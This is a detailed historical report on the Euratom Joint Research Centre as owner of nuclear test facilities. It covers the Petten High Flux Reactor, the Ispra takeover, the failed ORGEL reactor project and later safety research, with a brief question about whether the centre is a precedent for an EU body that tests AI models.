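# The Euratom Joint Research Centre as a supranational owner of nuclear test facilities

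## What Euratom and its Joint Research Centre are, and who licenses reactors in Europe

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's own research department. It began as a nuclear laboratory. In 1957 six states signed a treaty in Rome that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and obliged the Commission to set up a research centre. Euratom is still legally separate from the European Union, but both are served by the same Commission and the same Council of member states' ministers. According to the JRC's *60 stories, 60 years of scientific advice for Europe*, the centre dropped "nuclear" from its name in the 1970s, when it officially took up environmental research, remote sensing and solar power. Its leaflet *Germany and its collaboration with the European Commission's science and knowledge service* (2020) put the staff at 2,800 in five countries.

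The JRC's facilities include a working nuclear reactor, the High Flux Reactor (HFR) at Petten, on the Dutch coast, which has run since 1961. According to the European Commission's *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2020-2023* (2025), Euratom owns the reactor under a 99-year lease, the Dutch company Nuclear Research and Consultancy Group (NRG) runs it, and the Dutch nuclear regulator, the ANVS, licenses it. Neither the JRC nor any other part of the Commission licenses reactors anywhere. This combination of European ownership and national licensing fits what the member states agreed to in 1957.

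### What the Euratom Treaty provides for research

Articles 4 to 11 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) cover research. Article 4 makes the Commission responsible for promoting nuclear research in the member states and for "complementing it" with a Community programme, so national laboratories stay in place. Article 5 lets the Commission ask these laboratories for their research plans, give an opinion on each, and discourage needless duplication.

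Under Article 8, the Commission "shall establish a Joint Nuclear Research Centre", which carries out the research programmes and any other tasks the Commission assigns to it. The centre must also provide a uniform nuclear terminology and a standard system of measurements, which laboratories in different countries need to compare results. The arrangement is supranational because the Commission sets up the centre and assigns its work in the name of the Community, unlike a laboratory that several states build together and in which each keeps a share.

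Under Article 7, the Council decides unanimously on research programmes proposed by the Commission. No programme may run for more than five years, and the money for it must go into the Community's research budget each year. A single government can therefore block a programme, and it gets a new opportunity at least every five years. Five years is short for a reactor, which takes years to build and may run for decades.

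Article 6(c), the provision most relevant to test facilities, allows the Commission to encourage research in the member states by placing "installations, equipment or expert assistance" at the disposal of states, persons or companies, free or for payment. This implies that the Community would have its own machines for others to use. Nothing in Articles 4 to 11 gives the Commission or its centre a say in whether a reactor is safe enough to operate.

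Article 8 also permits separate establishments "for geographical or functional reasons", and the centre now has six sites. Its *JRC sites across Europe* describes them and their current work.

| Site | Country | Work today |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Belgium | Headquarters; scientific, technical and financial management |
| Geel | Belgium | Reference materials and measurement methods, including nuclear measurements |
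| Ispra | Italy | Mostly non-nuclear: transport, space, security, health, climate; also nuclear safeguards and non-proliferation |
| Karlsruhe | Germany | The core of the JRC's research on nuclear safety and security |
| Petten | Netherlands | Energy, transport, climate and nuclear safety; the HFR is on the same research campus |
| Seville | Spain | Research in support of EU policy |

Ispra has changed the most. It opened as a nuclear site and is now the Commission's third-largest site, after Brussels and Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC Ispra, Italy* lists only safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons), non-proliferation and nuclear security as the site's remaining nuclear work.

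### Direct action, research under contract and supplementary programmes

The Commission uses the term "direct action" for research done by JRC staff in JRC laboratories. Article 10 also allows it to contract out parts of the research programme to member states, companies, non-member countries or international organisations. Today most outside work is funded through grants to groups of laboratories and firms, which is called "indirect action".

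Euratom's research programme has a budget of about €598 million for 2026 and 2027, according to *Euratom research and training programme (2026–2027)*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. The JRC gets €230.5 million of this for direct action, while outside groups get €252.5 million for fusion and €115.3 million for fission, nuclear safety and radiation protection. The JRC thus receives nearly two fifths of the total, and twice what outside groups receive for fission and safety. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation establishing the Research and Training Programme* (2025) makes the split indicative, but does not allow the Commission to deviate from the JRC's amount.

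The HFR fits neither category well. Euratom owns it, which suggests direct action, but its operators work for a Dutch company, and the money to run it comes from a supplementary programme rather than the €230.5 million.

Every member state pays for a common programme through the Community budget, whether or not it is interested in the research, while only the states that choose to join pay for a supplementary programme. The HFR ran as a common programme until 1971 and has been funded through supplementary programmes since, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Article 7 does not mention supplementary programmes, but the Commission and the Council treat it as the legal basis for them, so the unanimity rule applies to these programmes too.

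Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the adoption of the 2024-2027 high flux reactor* (2025), the current programme costs €26,815,000 over four years. The Netherlands contributes €26,215,000, almost 98 per cent, through NRG, and France contributes the remaining €600,000 through the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. The money enters the general budget of the Union, but the Commission may spend it only on this programme. Both contributions are fixed and do not rise if operation or maintenance costs more than planned. The Commission pays nothing towards running or repairing the reactor from its own institutional budget.

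So all the member states vote and two of them pay. A government with no interest in Petten can agree at no cost to itself, which probably helps explain why the arrangement has lasted more than fifty years. But it does not produce quick decisions. The previous programme expired at the end of 2023, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/1134* (2025), the adopted version of the same text, dates from 22 May 2025, so it had to apply retroactively by almost seventeen months.

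### Why regulators need test facilities, and what kinds there are

Someone judging a reactor's safety needs to know things that nobody can find out by testing the reactor itself, such as what happens to the fuel when a main cooling pipe breaks, or how brittle the steel vessel will be after forty years of radiation. Nobody would deliberately break the pipe in a working power station, and regulators cannot wait forty years to decide on a licence.

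Engineers instead use large computer models, called codes. A code for a cooling accident divides the pipes and the core into many small volumes and calculates the pressure, temperature and flow in each, one short time step after another. Some of its equations come from basic physics and require mass and energy to balance. The rest are formulas fitted to measurements, such as those for how fast heat passes from a hot fuel rod into a churning mixture of water and steam. Such a formula may fail badly outside the conditions of the original measurements, and the code will still produce a smooth and plausible curve. Engineers can detect these failures by comparing the code's results with an experiment, preferably one that its developers did not use for tuning.

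The same holds for fuel. The JRC maintains its own code, TRANSURANUS, which computes the thermal and mechanical behaviour of a single fuel rod. The JRC's *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security* lists it among the centre's scientific tools. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on the HFR describes fuel codes as essential for designing, qualifying and independently assessing fuel. It adds that more accurate codes depend on a better understanding of how fuel changes under irradiation. Gaining that understanding requires irradiating fuel and measuring it.

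This is the job of a materials-testing reactor, which produces no electricity. Its small core gives off a very dense stream of neutrons, with room in and around it for samples. The HFR has a power of 45 megawatts, a small fraction of the heat output of a large power reactor. Operators can put samples in the core, in the reflector (the layer around the core that sends escaping neutrons back) or in the pool alongside. The samples sit in a capsule, often with instruments that record temperature or strain during the irradiation. Afterwards technicians take them apart by remote control in hot cells, which are rooms with thick shielding.

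The quantity that counts is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of the sample. With a steady stream it is simply flux times time:

$$\Phi = \varphi \cdot t$$

A materials-testing reactor with a flux of 10<sup>14</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second delivers a fluence of about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> neutrons per square centimetre in thirty days. The vessel wall of a power reactor takes decades to receive as much, because it is much further from the fuel, where the flux is far lower. Damage that builds up in a month is not always the same as damage that builds up over forty years at the same fluence, so researchers have to check for the difference.

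To study a broken pipe, engineers use a different kind of facility, which contains no nuclear fuel. Electrically heated rods replace the fuel rods, but the pumps, pipes and steam generators are real. The crew brings the water to the pressure and temperature of a working reactor. Then they open a break and gradually reduce the heating power to imitate the heat that nuclear fuel still gives off after shutdown. Hundreds of sensors record what the water and steam do over the following seconds and minutes.

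These rigs are much smaller than a power station, and their builders usually reduce power and volume by the same ratio. A rig with one five-hundredth of the volume of a 3,000-megawatt reactor needs 6 megawatts of heating. Narrow pipes have more wall area relative to the water they hold, so they lose heat faster than the plant's pipes, and a code that matches the rig may still be wrong at full size. Engineers therefore like to compare a code with several rigs of different sizes. They also can't use an electrically heated rig to study radiation damage, because it produces no neutrons.

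### Who does what in nuclear licensing

The two kinds of facility also differ in law. *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), which the Council of the European Union tightened in 2014, sets the common framework for nuclear safety. It covers power stations, fuel plants and research reactors, as long as they are civilian and need a licence. This includes reactors at European research centres, with no exemption for those the Community owns, but rigs without nuclear fuel are not on the directive's list.

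The directive defines a licence as a legal document "granted under the jurisdiction of a Member State" that confers responsibility for building, operating or dismantling an installation. The organisation that receives it, the licence holder, bears the prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. The licence holder is also responsible for its contractors.

The operator of a nuclear plant normally holds its licence. At Petten, the operator and the licence holder were different organisations for years. NRG had long been running the HFR, but the JRC still held the licence in May 2004, as the Dutch advisory commission on environmental assessment noted in Commissie m.e.r.'s *Modificatie Hoge Flux Reactor te Petten* (2004). The JRC, a department of the European Commission, was therefore answerable to the Dutch state for the safety of a reactor it did not operate. NRG took over the licence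 in February 2005.

Each member state must maintain a national regulator that may not take instructions from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The regulator requires the licence holder to show that the installation meets national rules, checks this through its own assessments and inspections, and can have operation suspended. The Commission could hardly meet this independence requirement, because Article 4 of the treaty makes it responsible for promoting nuclear research.

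The regulator oversees even small matters. In March 2022 NRG obtained a licence to alter the water supply of the HFR's horizontal irradiation tubes, and anyone with an interest had until 20 April to object, according to ANVS's *Kennisgeving Kernenergiewet* (2022). Between 2020 and 2023 the regulator received eleven notifications of events at the reactor, all at level 0 of the international scale, which means they had no safety significance. One concerned a leak in the lining of the reactor pool, and the reactor restarted only after the regulator had received a safety assessment and given its approval. Other installations on the Petten campus have their own licences. When the company, by then named NRG PALLAS, wanted a higher limit for the radiation dose at the internal site boundary, it again had to apply to the Dutch authority, which published a draft for comment and received one response,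 according to ANVS's *Licence for NRG PALLAS change to limit of internal site boundary dose* (2025).

Few regulators have all the expertise they need in-house, and the directive allows them to use outside scientific help. Organisations that regularly provide it are called technical support organisations. They review safety cases, run accident codes and sometimes do experiments, then advise the regulator, which makes the decision. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency in Vienna, has published a guide to how they work. ETSON, a network of these organisations, has seventeen members in the EU and associated members in Japan, Ukraine and the United Kingdom (ETSON, 2023). The JRC counts ETSON and the national safety authorities among its partners.

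The Commission proposes safety rules for the whole Community. Through the JRC, it also holds facilities, does research, and supplies data and advice on request. It does not grant, change or withdraw reactor licences.

The European Union enforces its rules on general-purpose AI models through the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. The JRC has had reactors and test rigs for six decades. Is it a precedent for an EU body that tests AI models with its own staff, on equipment it owns or controls?

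## 1957 to 1973: national sites become Community property, and the ORGEL reactor project fails

The Euratom Treaty left the Commission to choose the site of its new research centre. The Commission had money for the centre but lacked buildings, reactors and people who knew how to run them. The first research programme, for 1958 to 1962, had a budget of 215 million units of account (u.a.), the Communities' accounting currency, each worth one US dollar until 1971. According to Guzzetti (1995), in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, 66 million of this was for the centre's laboratories and equipment, 60 million for prototype reactors and 34.4 million for a high flux reactor. The total budget was less than a quarter of what the six member states were spending on the same research themselves.

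### Building a centre or taking one over

Jules Guéron, a French chemist, became Euratom's director-general for research in January 1958. In a note of 16 April, he wrote that the Commission could either build a new centre or persuade a government to hand over a national one. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land* (Gerlini, 2024) uses the Commission's archives to reconstruct the debate that followed.

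Guéron preferred a takeover, mainly because it would save time and scarce technical staff. A government that gave up a centre would get a prestigious European institution on its soil, and Euratom's money would make the centre bigger than the country could have made it alone. He called this "European naturalization". The former owner would remain as a privileged tenant for a transitional period. He also thought that a government that handed over a working laboratory would be far more committed than one that promised to help with an empty site.

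He also wanted conditions on the host state. It should not open a new national centre for at least five years without Euratom's approval, and it should not also host the Communities' headquarters. Saclay, near Paris, was too big for Euratom's budget and too closely tied to the French weapons programme. Mol in Belgium, Grenoble in France and Karlsruhe in Germany all looked technically suitable. Italy had no large centre in operation, but its national committee for nuclear research, the CNRN, was building one at Ispra, near Lake Maggiore.

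On 7 July 1958 the Commission decided in principle to consider taking over existing national sites first. Paul de Groote, its Belgian member, then drew up criteria for the site. It needed firm ground, room to grow, plenty of cooling water, a high-voltage supply and some distance from large towns in case of an accident. It should also have forests, lakes or mountains nearby, because the centre ought to be "populated by happy people, living comfortably".

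Guéron himself preferred Grenoble, and he negotiated with France separately. Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958. Louis Armand, the Commission's French president, seems to have supported the Grenoble plan, but Étienne Hirsch replaced him early in 1959. When Hirsch raised the matter with Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of the French CEA, Perrin broke off the talks. Hirsch and Guéron then turned to Karlsruhe, but the German authorities declined because they already had enough trouble "Germanizing" the site.

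That left Ispra, which Enrico Medi, the Commission's Italian vice-president, had been proposing since the previous autumn. On 28 April 1959 Euratom's Scientific and Technical Committee, a panel of experts from the six states, agreed to it, with Perrin strongly in favour. Guéron's verdict was "Ispra, faute de mieux" (for want of anything better). France and Germany had kept the centres he had asked for, and Ispra was still under construction.

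### The Ispra agreement of 22 July 1959

Hirsch signed the agreement with the Italian government in Rome. Its text is in the government's ratification bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell'Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea* (1960). Under Article 1, Italy put the Ispra centre and about 160 hectares of land at Euratom's disposal for 99 years, at a symbolic rent of one unit of account a year. Sogin's *Ispra-1 reactor*, a web page by the company now responsible for dismantling the site's first reactor, gives the term as 90 years, but the treaty clearly specifies 99. Ispra became Community property only in a loose sense, because Euratom got a lease, which runs until about 2059. The European Union uses the site under the same agreement, according to the Joint Research Centre's *JRC Ispra Site Environmental Legal Statement*.

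Italy also promised to finish the buildings, at a cost of up to 9 million u.a. by the end of 1962. With the existing plant, valued at 6 million, its contribution came to 15 million. Euratom committed 24 million for equipment and 16 million for running the centre over the same period.

Italian newspapers began reporting the planned transfer on 30 May 1959, and most of their articles opposed it. Critics complained that Italy was losing its only nuclear centre after spending billions of lire on it. Ispra was absorbing 40 per cent of the Italian nuclear budget. The government replied that it was acquiring the common centre for Italy, not ceding Ispra. It also argued that Italy had to pay 23 per cent of Euratom's research budget wherever the money went, so it was better to have Euratom spend 25 billion lire at Ispra than in Belgium. Italy would get that spending on its territory for 10 billion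 lire of its own.

This sum was too favourable, because on top of the 10 billion Italy would have to pay its share of Euratom's 25 billion, which the government put at 5.5 billion. Santero (1960), in *Approvazione ed esecuzione dell'Accordo fra il Governo italiano e la Commissione europea*, recommended the bill on behalf of the Senate's foreign affairs committee, but attached an opinion from the finance committee, some of whose members doubted the financial advantages and would have preferred a common centre separate from Ispra.

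Parliament nevertheless approved the agreement, ratifying it by a law of 1 August 1960. The handover took place in stages over thirty months. A Community director was to replace the Italian one after six months, while Italian staff would remain responsible for the reactor, Ispra-1, for another two years. Italy's own research programme had priority in the meantime. The actual dates fit this timetable. Gerlini dates the formal transfer to 1 March 1961, and Euratom took over the management of Ispra-1 on 1 March 1963.

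The first Community staff had arrived in July 1960. One of them later recalled "no furniture, and no chairs", because the departing Italian researchers had taken them. Italy had promised 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of that year but failed to deliver them, so the centre's management had to book about 150 hotel rooms. Real research could not start until mid-1961.

### Why there were four sites

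Guéron had warned that negotiations might produce a centre spread too thinly. The Commission had discussed a network of centres as early as June 1958, and that summer the governments offered sites in several countries. France proposed Grenoble for nuclear fusion research. The Dutch offered a site with a high flux reactor, and the Germans a laboratory for plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Belgium mainly wanted the Communities' headquarters and was content with a small centre at Mol. Medi's first plan had put the bureau for nuclear measurements at Ispra, but he moved it to Belgium at de Groote's request.

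The agreement on Karlsruhe came into force in December 1960. Belgium signed an agreement for the measurements bureau at Geel in June 1961, and the Netherlands signed one for Petten a month later. France, whose nuclear programme was the most advanced of the six, ended up without a site. More than half of the centre's 1,466 scientific and technical staff worked at Ispra in 1961.

CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, part of an online archive on European integration, blames the split across several sites on fair return (in French, *juste retour*), the demand that each state get back in contracts or sites about what it pays in. This is too simple, because the governments had made their offers by the autumn of 1958 and fair return became an explicit doctrine only around 1961. But they had the same motive from the start, as the Italian government's calculations about Ispra show. Using several sites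 was also practical, because the Commission could start work sooner in existing laboratories and the host countries paid a good part of the cost.

### ORGEL, a reactor for the whole Community

Euratom needed a project for its largest site. *Euratom's Research Activities* (Guéron and Leny, 1962) says that Euratom's research was meant both to help national programmes and to include independent work outside the national plans, so that Euratom could support its own judgment. It gives ORGEL as an example of this independent work.

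Most power reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but also absorbs many of them. A reactor that uses it therefore needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the readily split isotope than natural uranium does, and in the 1950s the United States was almost the only supplier. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. It is less convenient as a coolant because it must be kept under high pressure to reach a useful temperature, and at that pressure it leaks.

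ORGEL's designers kept heavy water as the moderator and cooled the fuel with a separate organic liquid, a mixture of hydrocarbons called polyphenyls. The name comes from the French *organique* and *eau lourde* (heavy water). The liquid could leave the reactor at about 400°C under a pressure of less than 20 atmospheres, so the designers expected to be able to use cheap pipes of aluminium or mild steel. In 1958 the promoters of organic cooling hoped to borrow techniques and materials from the oil industry.

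Natural uranium leaves few neutrons to spare, and the organic coolant absorbs some of those. To limit the amount of coolant, the designers had to pack the fuel pins so tightly that they almost touched. If the fuel swelled by 2 per cent under irradiation, the coolant channel shrank by 20 per cent and the pins overheated. Partly for this reason, the team gave up uranium metal in 1962 and turned to uranium carbide in a casing of sintered aluminium powder. Both materials were new and needed testing in a reactor.

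These details come from the official post-mortem, *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971). J.C. Leny directed the project and S. Orlowski was his deputy. Guéron, their superior, had insisted that they write it and praised the result in a foreword. They had every reason to blame Brussels and the national capitals for the failure, but they are frank about technical setbacks and give dates for almost everything.

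By their account, the Commission wanted a reactor type that would belong to the Community as a whole and serve as the "backbone" of the research centre. Heavy water was a reasonable choice because France was already studying a heavy-water reactor cooled with carbon dioxide, and Siemens was working on one in Germany that used heavy water as coolant too. Euratom first sought agreement on a single variant. When this failed, it chose a third that neither country was developing. This avoided duplication, but it also meant that no large member state had a programme of its own that depended on ORGEL. France approved. German industry objected that a publicly funded institution had no right to develop power reactors, and the German government, reserved at first, came to oppose the project over the years.

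### Twenty-nine months to a decision

The staff knew from October 1959 that testing fuel came first. The two large European reactors that might have had room, BR-2 at Mol and the HFR at Petten, were still unfinished, and neither suited the purpose. BR-2's channels were wide enough for a full-size ORGEL assembly, but its zone of intense neutrons was less than 50 centimetres high, so the stresses along the fuel would have been untypical. Leny's team wanted its own reactor, built around test loops, which are separate cooling circuits that each carry experimental fuel through the core. They named it ESSOR, from *essai ORGEL*, or ORGEL test.

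The specifications were ready on 20 September 1960, and in October the Commission invited nine firms to bid. Eight did, and two or three clearly stood out. But the Commission felt it should involve industry from the whole Community, not a firm of one nationality, in the only big construction job on its programme, so it asked the firms to form consortia. Two consortia submitted designs in May 1961. In July the Commission chose the design by GAAA, a French company, and Interatom, a German one.

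The Commission had not yet decided to build, however. Some still supported test loops in the existing reactors at Mol and Petten, while others wanted to go straight to a small reactor cooled entirely by organic liquid. The Commission ordered a more detailed design and also received a full plan for a loop in BR-2 for comparison. In spring 1962, a joint committee of experts from the six countries unanimously favoured ESSOR. Both options still remained in the draft programme until a last-minute cut of 10 million u.a. left no money for the BR-2 loop.

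On 10 October 1962 the Commission decided to build ESSOR at Ispra, 29 months after the project's staff had urged it to develop irradiation facilities as quickly as possible. Part of the delay was ordinary caution about an expensive machine, and Leny concedes that one could argue the idea needed a first year to mature. The Community was also right to ask whether it needed a third materials-testing reactor when two were already coming into service. But the experts had answered that question by April 1962, and the design the Commission approved came from the consortium it had picked in July 1961.

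Construction went rather well by comparison. Workers poured the first concrete in July 1963. The team planned the work with PERT, a method from American military projects for mapping which tasks depend on others. ESSOR first went critical (sustained a chain reaction) on 19 March 1967, within 20 days of the date set in 1962. The reactor had a thermal power of 45 megawatts, and the complex also included a large storage pond and two laboratories for highly radioactive material.

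ECO, the project's other reactor, was a critical experiment, a reactor of practically no power in which physicists measure how neutrons behave in different arrangements of fuel. Leny and Orlowski admit that ORGEL did not strictly need it, since laboratories elsewhere could have done the most important measurements under contract. It was built partly to equip Ispra. The contractor had promised it in 22.5 months, but after 40 months the Commission took it over unfinished and completed the work itself. By the time ECO started up in December 1965, France was building a similar reactor of its own, and the hope of concentrating such work in one place had failed.

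### Fair return, budgets and staff

ORGEL was supposed to draw on the best laboratories in the Community, and in the early days, when Ispra barely existed, it did so through research contracts. The member states then began to apply fair return, the principle that each country should get back spending in proportion to its contribution.

Guzzetti traces the demand to Italy and the Benelux countries. France and Germany were building up their own nuclear industries, and the smaller states asked why they should finance Euratom research that would mostly benefit French and German firms. The Netherlands paid 6.9 per cent of the research budget and Belgium 9.9 per cent, and each wanted about as much back. France answered that contracts should go to the most experienced laboratories, and that the others could legitimately expect knowledge in return rather than contracts. Both positions were self-interested.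 The French approach would have produced better research but widened the gap that the smaller states had joined Euratom to close.

States can accept fair return across a large budget, where a contract lost in one field may be balanced by one won in another, but Euratom had to apply it within each project. For ORGEL, this meant that the laboratory best suited to a job could be in a country that was not due the contract. A new administrative procedure in July 1962 made awarding contracts extremely slow. From 1964, outside contracts and Ispra's own research were funded under separate budget headings, and the contracts dwindled until they stopped. On the ESSOR site, the Commission took eight months just to decide how to divide the contracts for the control system.

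In the Commission des Communautés européennes' *Les cadres juridiques de la coopération internationale en matière scientifique* (1970), Guéron and René Foch argued that fair return pushed every country towards the same kind of nuclear development, whereas a common market should bring a division of labour. They also argued that distributing money for political reasons had too often led to technically indefensible results. They thought the remedy was a wider range of joint programmes, so that a state could lose in one and gain in another.

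The annual budget was another obstacle. Euratom's second research programme ran from 1963 to 1967, and the Council's budget experts wanted each year's spending to stay close to a fifth of the total so that the funds would not run out early. They gradually applied this rule to every budget heading and item. Construction projects cannot follow such a rule, because most of the big contracts fall in the year after the decision to build. The legal and financial departments had to devise a system of partial commitments to get around it. Leny thought the rule had complicated everyone's life without helping anyone.

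Costs rose as well. Most of the supply contracts allowed for price increases, but the research budget did not. The Commission asked for more money in 1964 and got some after more than a year, on the understanding that there would be no further increase. To honour its contracts, it had to use much of the money it had set aside for starting up ESSOR, including funds to pay temporary specialists.

Industrial firms had supplied much of the labour to build the ESSOR reactor, but once it became critical in 1967, its operators had to be Euratom employees because Euratom was responsible for it. That same year, the member states put a ceiling on Euratom's staff. The Commission gave every free post to ESSOR, which angered the other laboratories at Ispra, but the team was still not ready in time.

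The reactor reached full power on 19 June 1969, more than two years after it had gone critical. Its test loops contained no organic coolant. In December 1968 the Council had ruled out starting up the organic circuits in 1969, although nobody had yet decided to end ORGEL. The only loop in operation belonged to Cirene, an Italian project for a reactor cooled with boiling water. ORGEL ended on 30 June 1969.

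Leny and Orlowski estimate that "the various forms of resistance" delayed ESSOR by at least three years, with one year lost before the decision to build, one during construction and one between criticality and full power. The figure is their own judgment, and the first two years are harder to check than the third. Their cost estimate is also rough, because Euratom had no central system for recording each project's costs.

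| Item | Cost (million u.a.) |
|---|---|
| ESSOR, including studies | 45 |
| ECO | 5 |
| Research at Ispra and under contract | 33 |
| Commission staff and related running costs (about 4,000 man-years) | about 60 |
| Total | about 143 |

ORGEL cost an estimated 150 million u.a. at most. The man-years cover only the Commission's own staff, and the firms that built ESSOR and ECO put in far more. At the project's peak, in 1965 and 1966, a little over 400 people worked on it, about 35 per cent of the staff at Ispra. Britain had spent about 300 million u.a. on its advanced gas-cooled reactor. ORGEL was not extravagant by the standards of the time, but it never reached the stage of a prototype power station.

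### Whether anyone would have bought it

From inside the project, ORGEL looks like a sound idea that the Community's procedures blocked. Leny concluded that the unanimity procedure of Article 7 was "highly likely" to halt a large technical project. Guzzetti gives more weight to the market and to the member states' disagreement over reactor types.

French engineers called this quarrel the *guerre des filières*, the war of the reactor lines. France had chosen reactors that used natural uranium, graphite and gas, largely to stay independent of the United States. American firms were offering light-water reactors, which use enriched uranium and ordinary water. Italy and the Benelux countries wanted Euratom to help them buy the American type, which was the cheapest available, but France found this unacceptable. Germany wanted to leave the choice to industry. The Commission tried to stay neutral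 and declared in 1966 that neither type had a decisive advantage, which did not help anyone choose between them. ORGEL was neither a gas-graphite nor a light-water reactor, and it was many years from being ready.

The dispute peaked in May 1965, when the Council met to revise the second programme. France accused Euratom of spreading its money over too many projects and scattering the research centre's sites for the sake of fair return. The ministers agreed on a budget of 430.5 million u.a., only slightly above the original, and moved 34.8 million from other work to Ispra for ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. Guzzetti regards this as a small Italian victory in the name of fair return. Fair return had cut ORGEL off from outside laboratories, but it also helped the project continue at Ispra.

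ORGEL had one good chance of outside support. In July 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a project for the same kind of reactor. The agency's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, came to Brussels that September, acknowledged that ORGEL was ahead and proposed cooperation. Euratom took five months to send a provisional reply, and the member states then argued over a draft agreement for 22 months. According to Guzzetti, France blocked it because it did not want to give away a European lead in heavy-water technology. The proposed cooperation lapsed when the Americans cancelled their project on 9 March 1967.

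Industry was not interested either. The Commission presented ORGEL to companies and electricity producers at Ispra in October 1965, but they had made their basic investments years earlier. In 1967 the Commission offered a premium for a complete design of a 250-megawatt power station. Only the group that had built ESSOR responded. Its design, submitted on the last day of 1968, had a fair price for a prototype, but the electricity would have cost more than electricity from a large light-water plant. The fuel, uranium carbide in an aluminium casing, was a particular problem because it would become cheap only if a factory made it for a whole series of reactors. By October 1969, utilities worldwide had light-water reactors with a total capacity of 82,000 megawatts in operation, under construction or on order.

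Leny and Orlowski acknowledge all of this in their chapter on the decision to stop, but they go further and call the lost years fatal. The American project is the best available check on that claim. It had excellent technical results and did not have to satisfy fair return or a Council of six governments, yet it lasted less than three years. It ended for budgetary reasons and because the boom in light-water orders had caused a shortage of reactor engineers. Canada, Euratom's partner in organic cooling since 1959, had also shifted its effort towards another coolant. With three more years, ORGEL might well have reached the prototype stage, but it is hard to see who would have ordered a second reactor.

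The delays more certainly damaged ESSOR as a test facility. The Community had built the reactor to test one kind of fuel, but no longer wanted that fuel in the month the reactor reached full power.

### The Council meeting of 6 December 1971

The second programme ended on 31 December 1967, and the member states could not agree on a third. They extended the second programme's work one year at a time, which ruled out new projects. From 1969 some of the work moved into supplementary programmes. The specialised laboratories at Karlsruhe and Geel could continue their existing work, but the general-purpose sites at Petten and Ispra had no real project left.

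In 1970 Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist, became the commissioner responsible for the centre. He proposed new staff contracts that would make it easier to move researchers or let them go, and staff at Ispra went on strike from 26 November to 7 December. Spinelli went there a few days later and told them that the centre had been dying when he took it on, and that he would have left it alone if he had wanted it dead. The Commission then drew up a three-year plan that included permanently closing ESSOR.

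Ministers discussed the plan on 6 December 1971, from ten in the morning until half past midnight. The only detailed account, which Guzzetti quotes at length, is by Spinelli, the Commission's spokesman that day. Four delegations backed him. Italy fought for ESSOR but was close to joining them. France rejected the plan. It would accept a common programme only if Karlsruhe continued in full, Geel at 80 per cent and Ispra at 12 per cent, with Petten closed. Anything else would have to be a supplementary programme paid for by the states that wanted it, chiefly Germany. France also wanted to divide the centre's overheads, nearly 80 per cent of its budget, among the programmes. Germany refused to pay on those terms.

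Someone then asked what would happen if there was no programme. Spinelli answered that the Commission would still have to pay wages, salaries and maintenance. At this point, he wrote, the French representative, Jean-Marc Boegner, woke up. France would pay more without a programme than with almost any programme the Council might adopt. Boegner argued that the Commission would then have to dismiss the staff, but he had to accept that only the Council could decide this. On 20 December the ministers renewed the previous year's programme with a few changes. Spinelli called the renewed programme pointless, but all the staff kept their jobs.

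The centre survived that meeting, though nobody had shown that its research was worth the money. The treaty had no procedure for closing it, and its staff cost nearly as much idle as at work. Some governments wanted it shut, according to Guzzetti. Others still believed in joint nuclear research, and others were defending the site in their own country. Spinelli thought that if the Council could not close the centre, an imperfect reform was better than carrying on as before.

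### From building reactors to studying their safety

On 5 February 1973, the Council agreed on a reform programme for 1973 to 1976. The Joint Research Centre gave up industrial reactor development. It would study the safety of nuclear fission over the long term and provide public services like those the measurements bureau at Geel already offered. It could also take up non-nuclear research under an article of the European Economic Community treaty. The scientific and technical staff shrank to 1,582 in 1974, although the centre was recruiting from three new member states. Under the second programme, the staff was to number 2,530 by the end of 1967.

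Italy took over ESSOR in 1973, though accounts of the date differ. Guzzetti makes the transfer part of the 1973 settlement in one place, but writes in another that the Commission handed the reactor over in 1967, as soon as it came into operation. Euratom was hiring ESSOR's operators in 1967, however, and ministers were still arguing about its closure in 1971. According to CORDIS's *Research and training programme (Euratom), 1973-1976*, the Commission's summary of the programme, the Italian government undertook to take over the complex from 1 March 1973 to 31 December 1976. The legal basis was Article 6(c) of the treaty, which provided for putting Community installations at the disposal of others and which the Council was now using to get a reactor off the common budget.

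The HFR continued to operate as a supplementary programme. The common programme included work on radioactive waste, plutonium, materials and nuclear measurements, as well as technical help for power station operators. For reactor safety, the centre was to study serious accidents and how to prevent them, coolant behaviour during accidents, the early detection of failures and the reliability of reactor systems.

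## 1973 to 1999: reactor accident experiments and inspection trials at Ispra

By 1980 reactor safety was the JRC's biggest subject. It took up 716 of the centre's 2,260 posts and about 151 million of the 511 million European units of account in its four-year programme, according to the European Commission's *Multiannual Program of the JRC 1980 1983* (1980). The European unit of account had replaced the older u.a. and was soon replaced by the ECU. The Commission intended the work for the companies that design and run reactors and the authorities that have to judge how safe those reactors are.

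Staff at Ispra did most of this work. They ran an electrically heated model of a reactor, melted core materials and organised trials of inspection methods. They also spent about 70 million ECU trying to find a use for ESSOR, the reactor left over from the ORGEL project, but carried out no tests.

### LOBI, a reactor cooling system at 1/712 scale

In a pressurised-water reactor, water at around 300°C carries heat from the core to the steam generators, and a pressure of about 155 atmospheres keeps it liquid. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam and rushes out, and the fuel begins to overheat. Engineers call this phase blowdown. LOBI (Loop for Blowdown Investigation) reproduced it with electric heaters.

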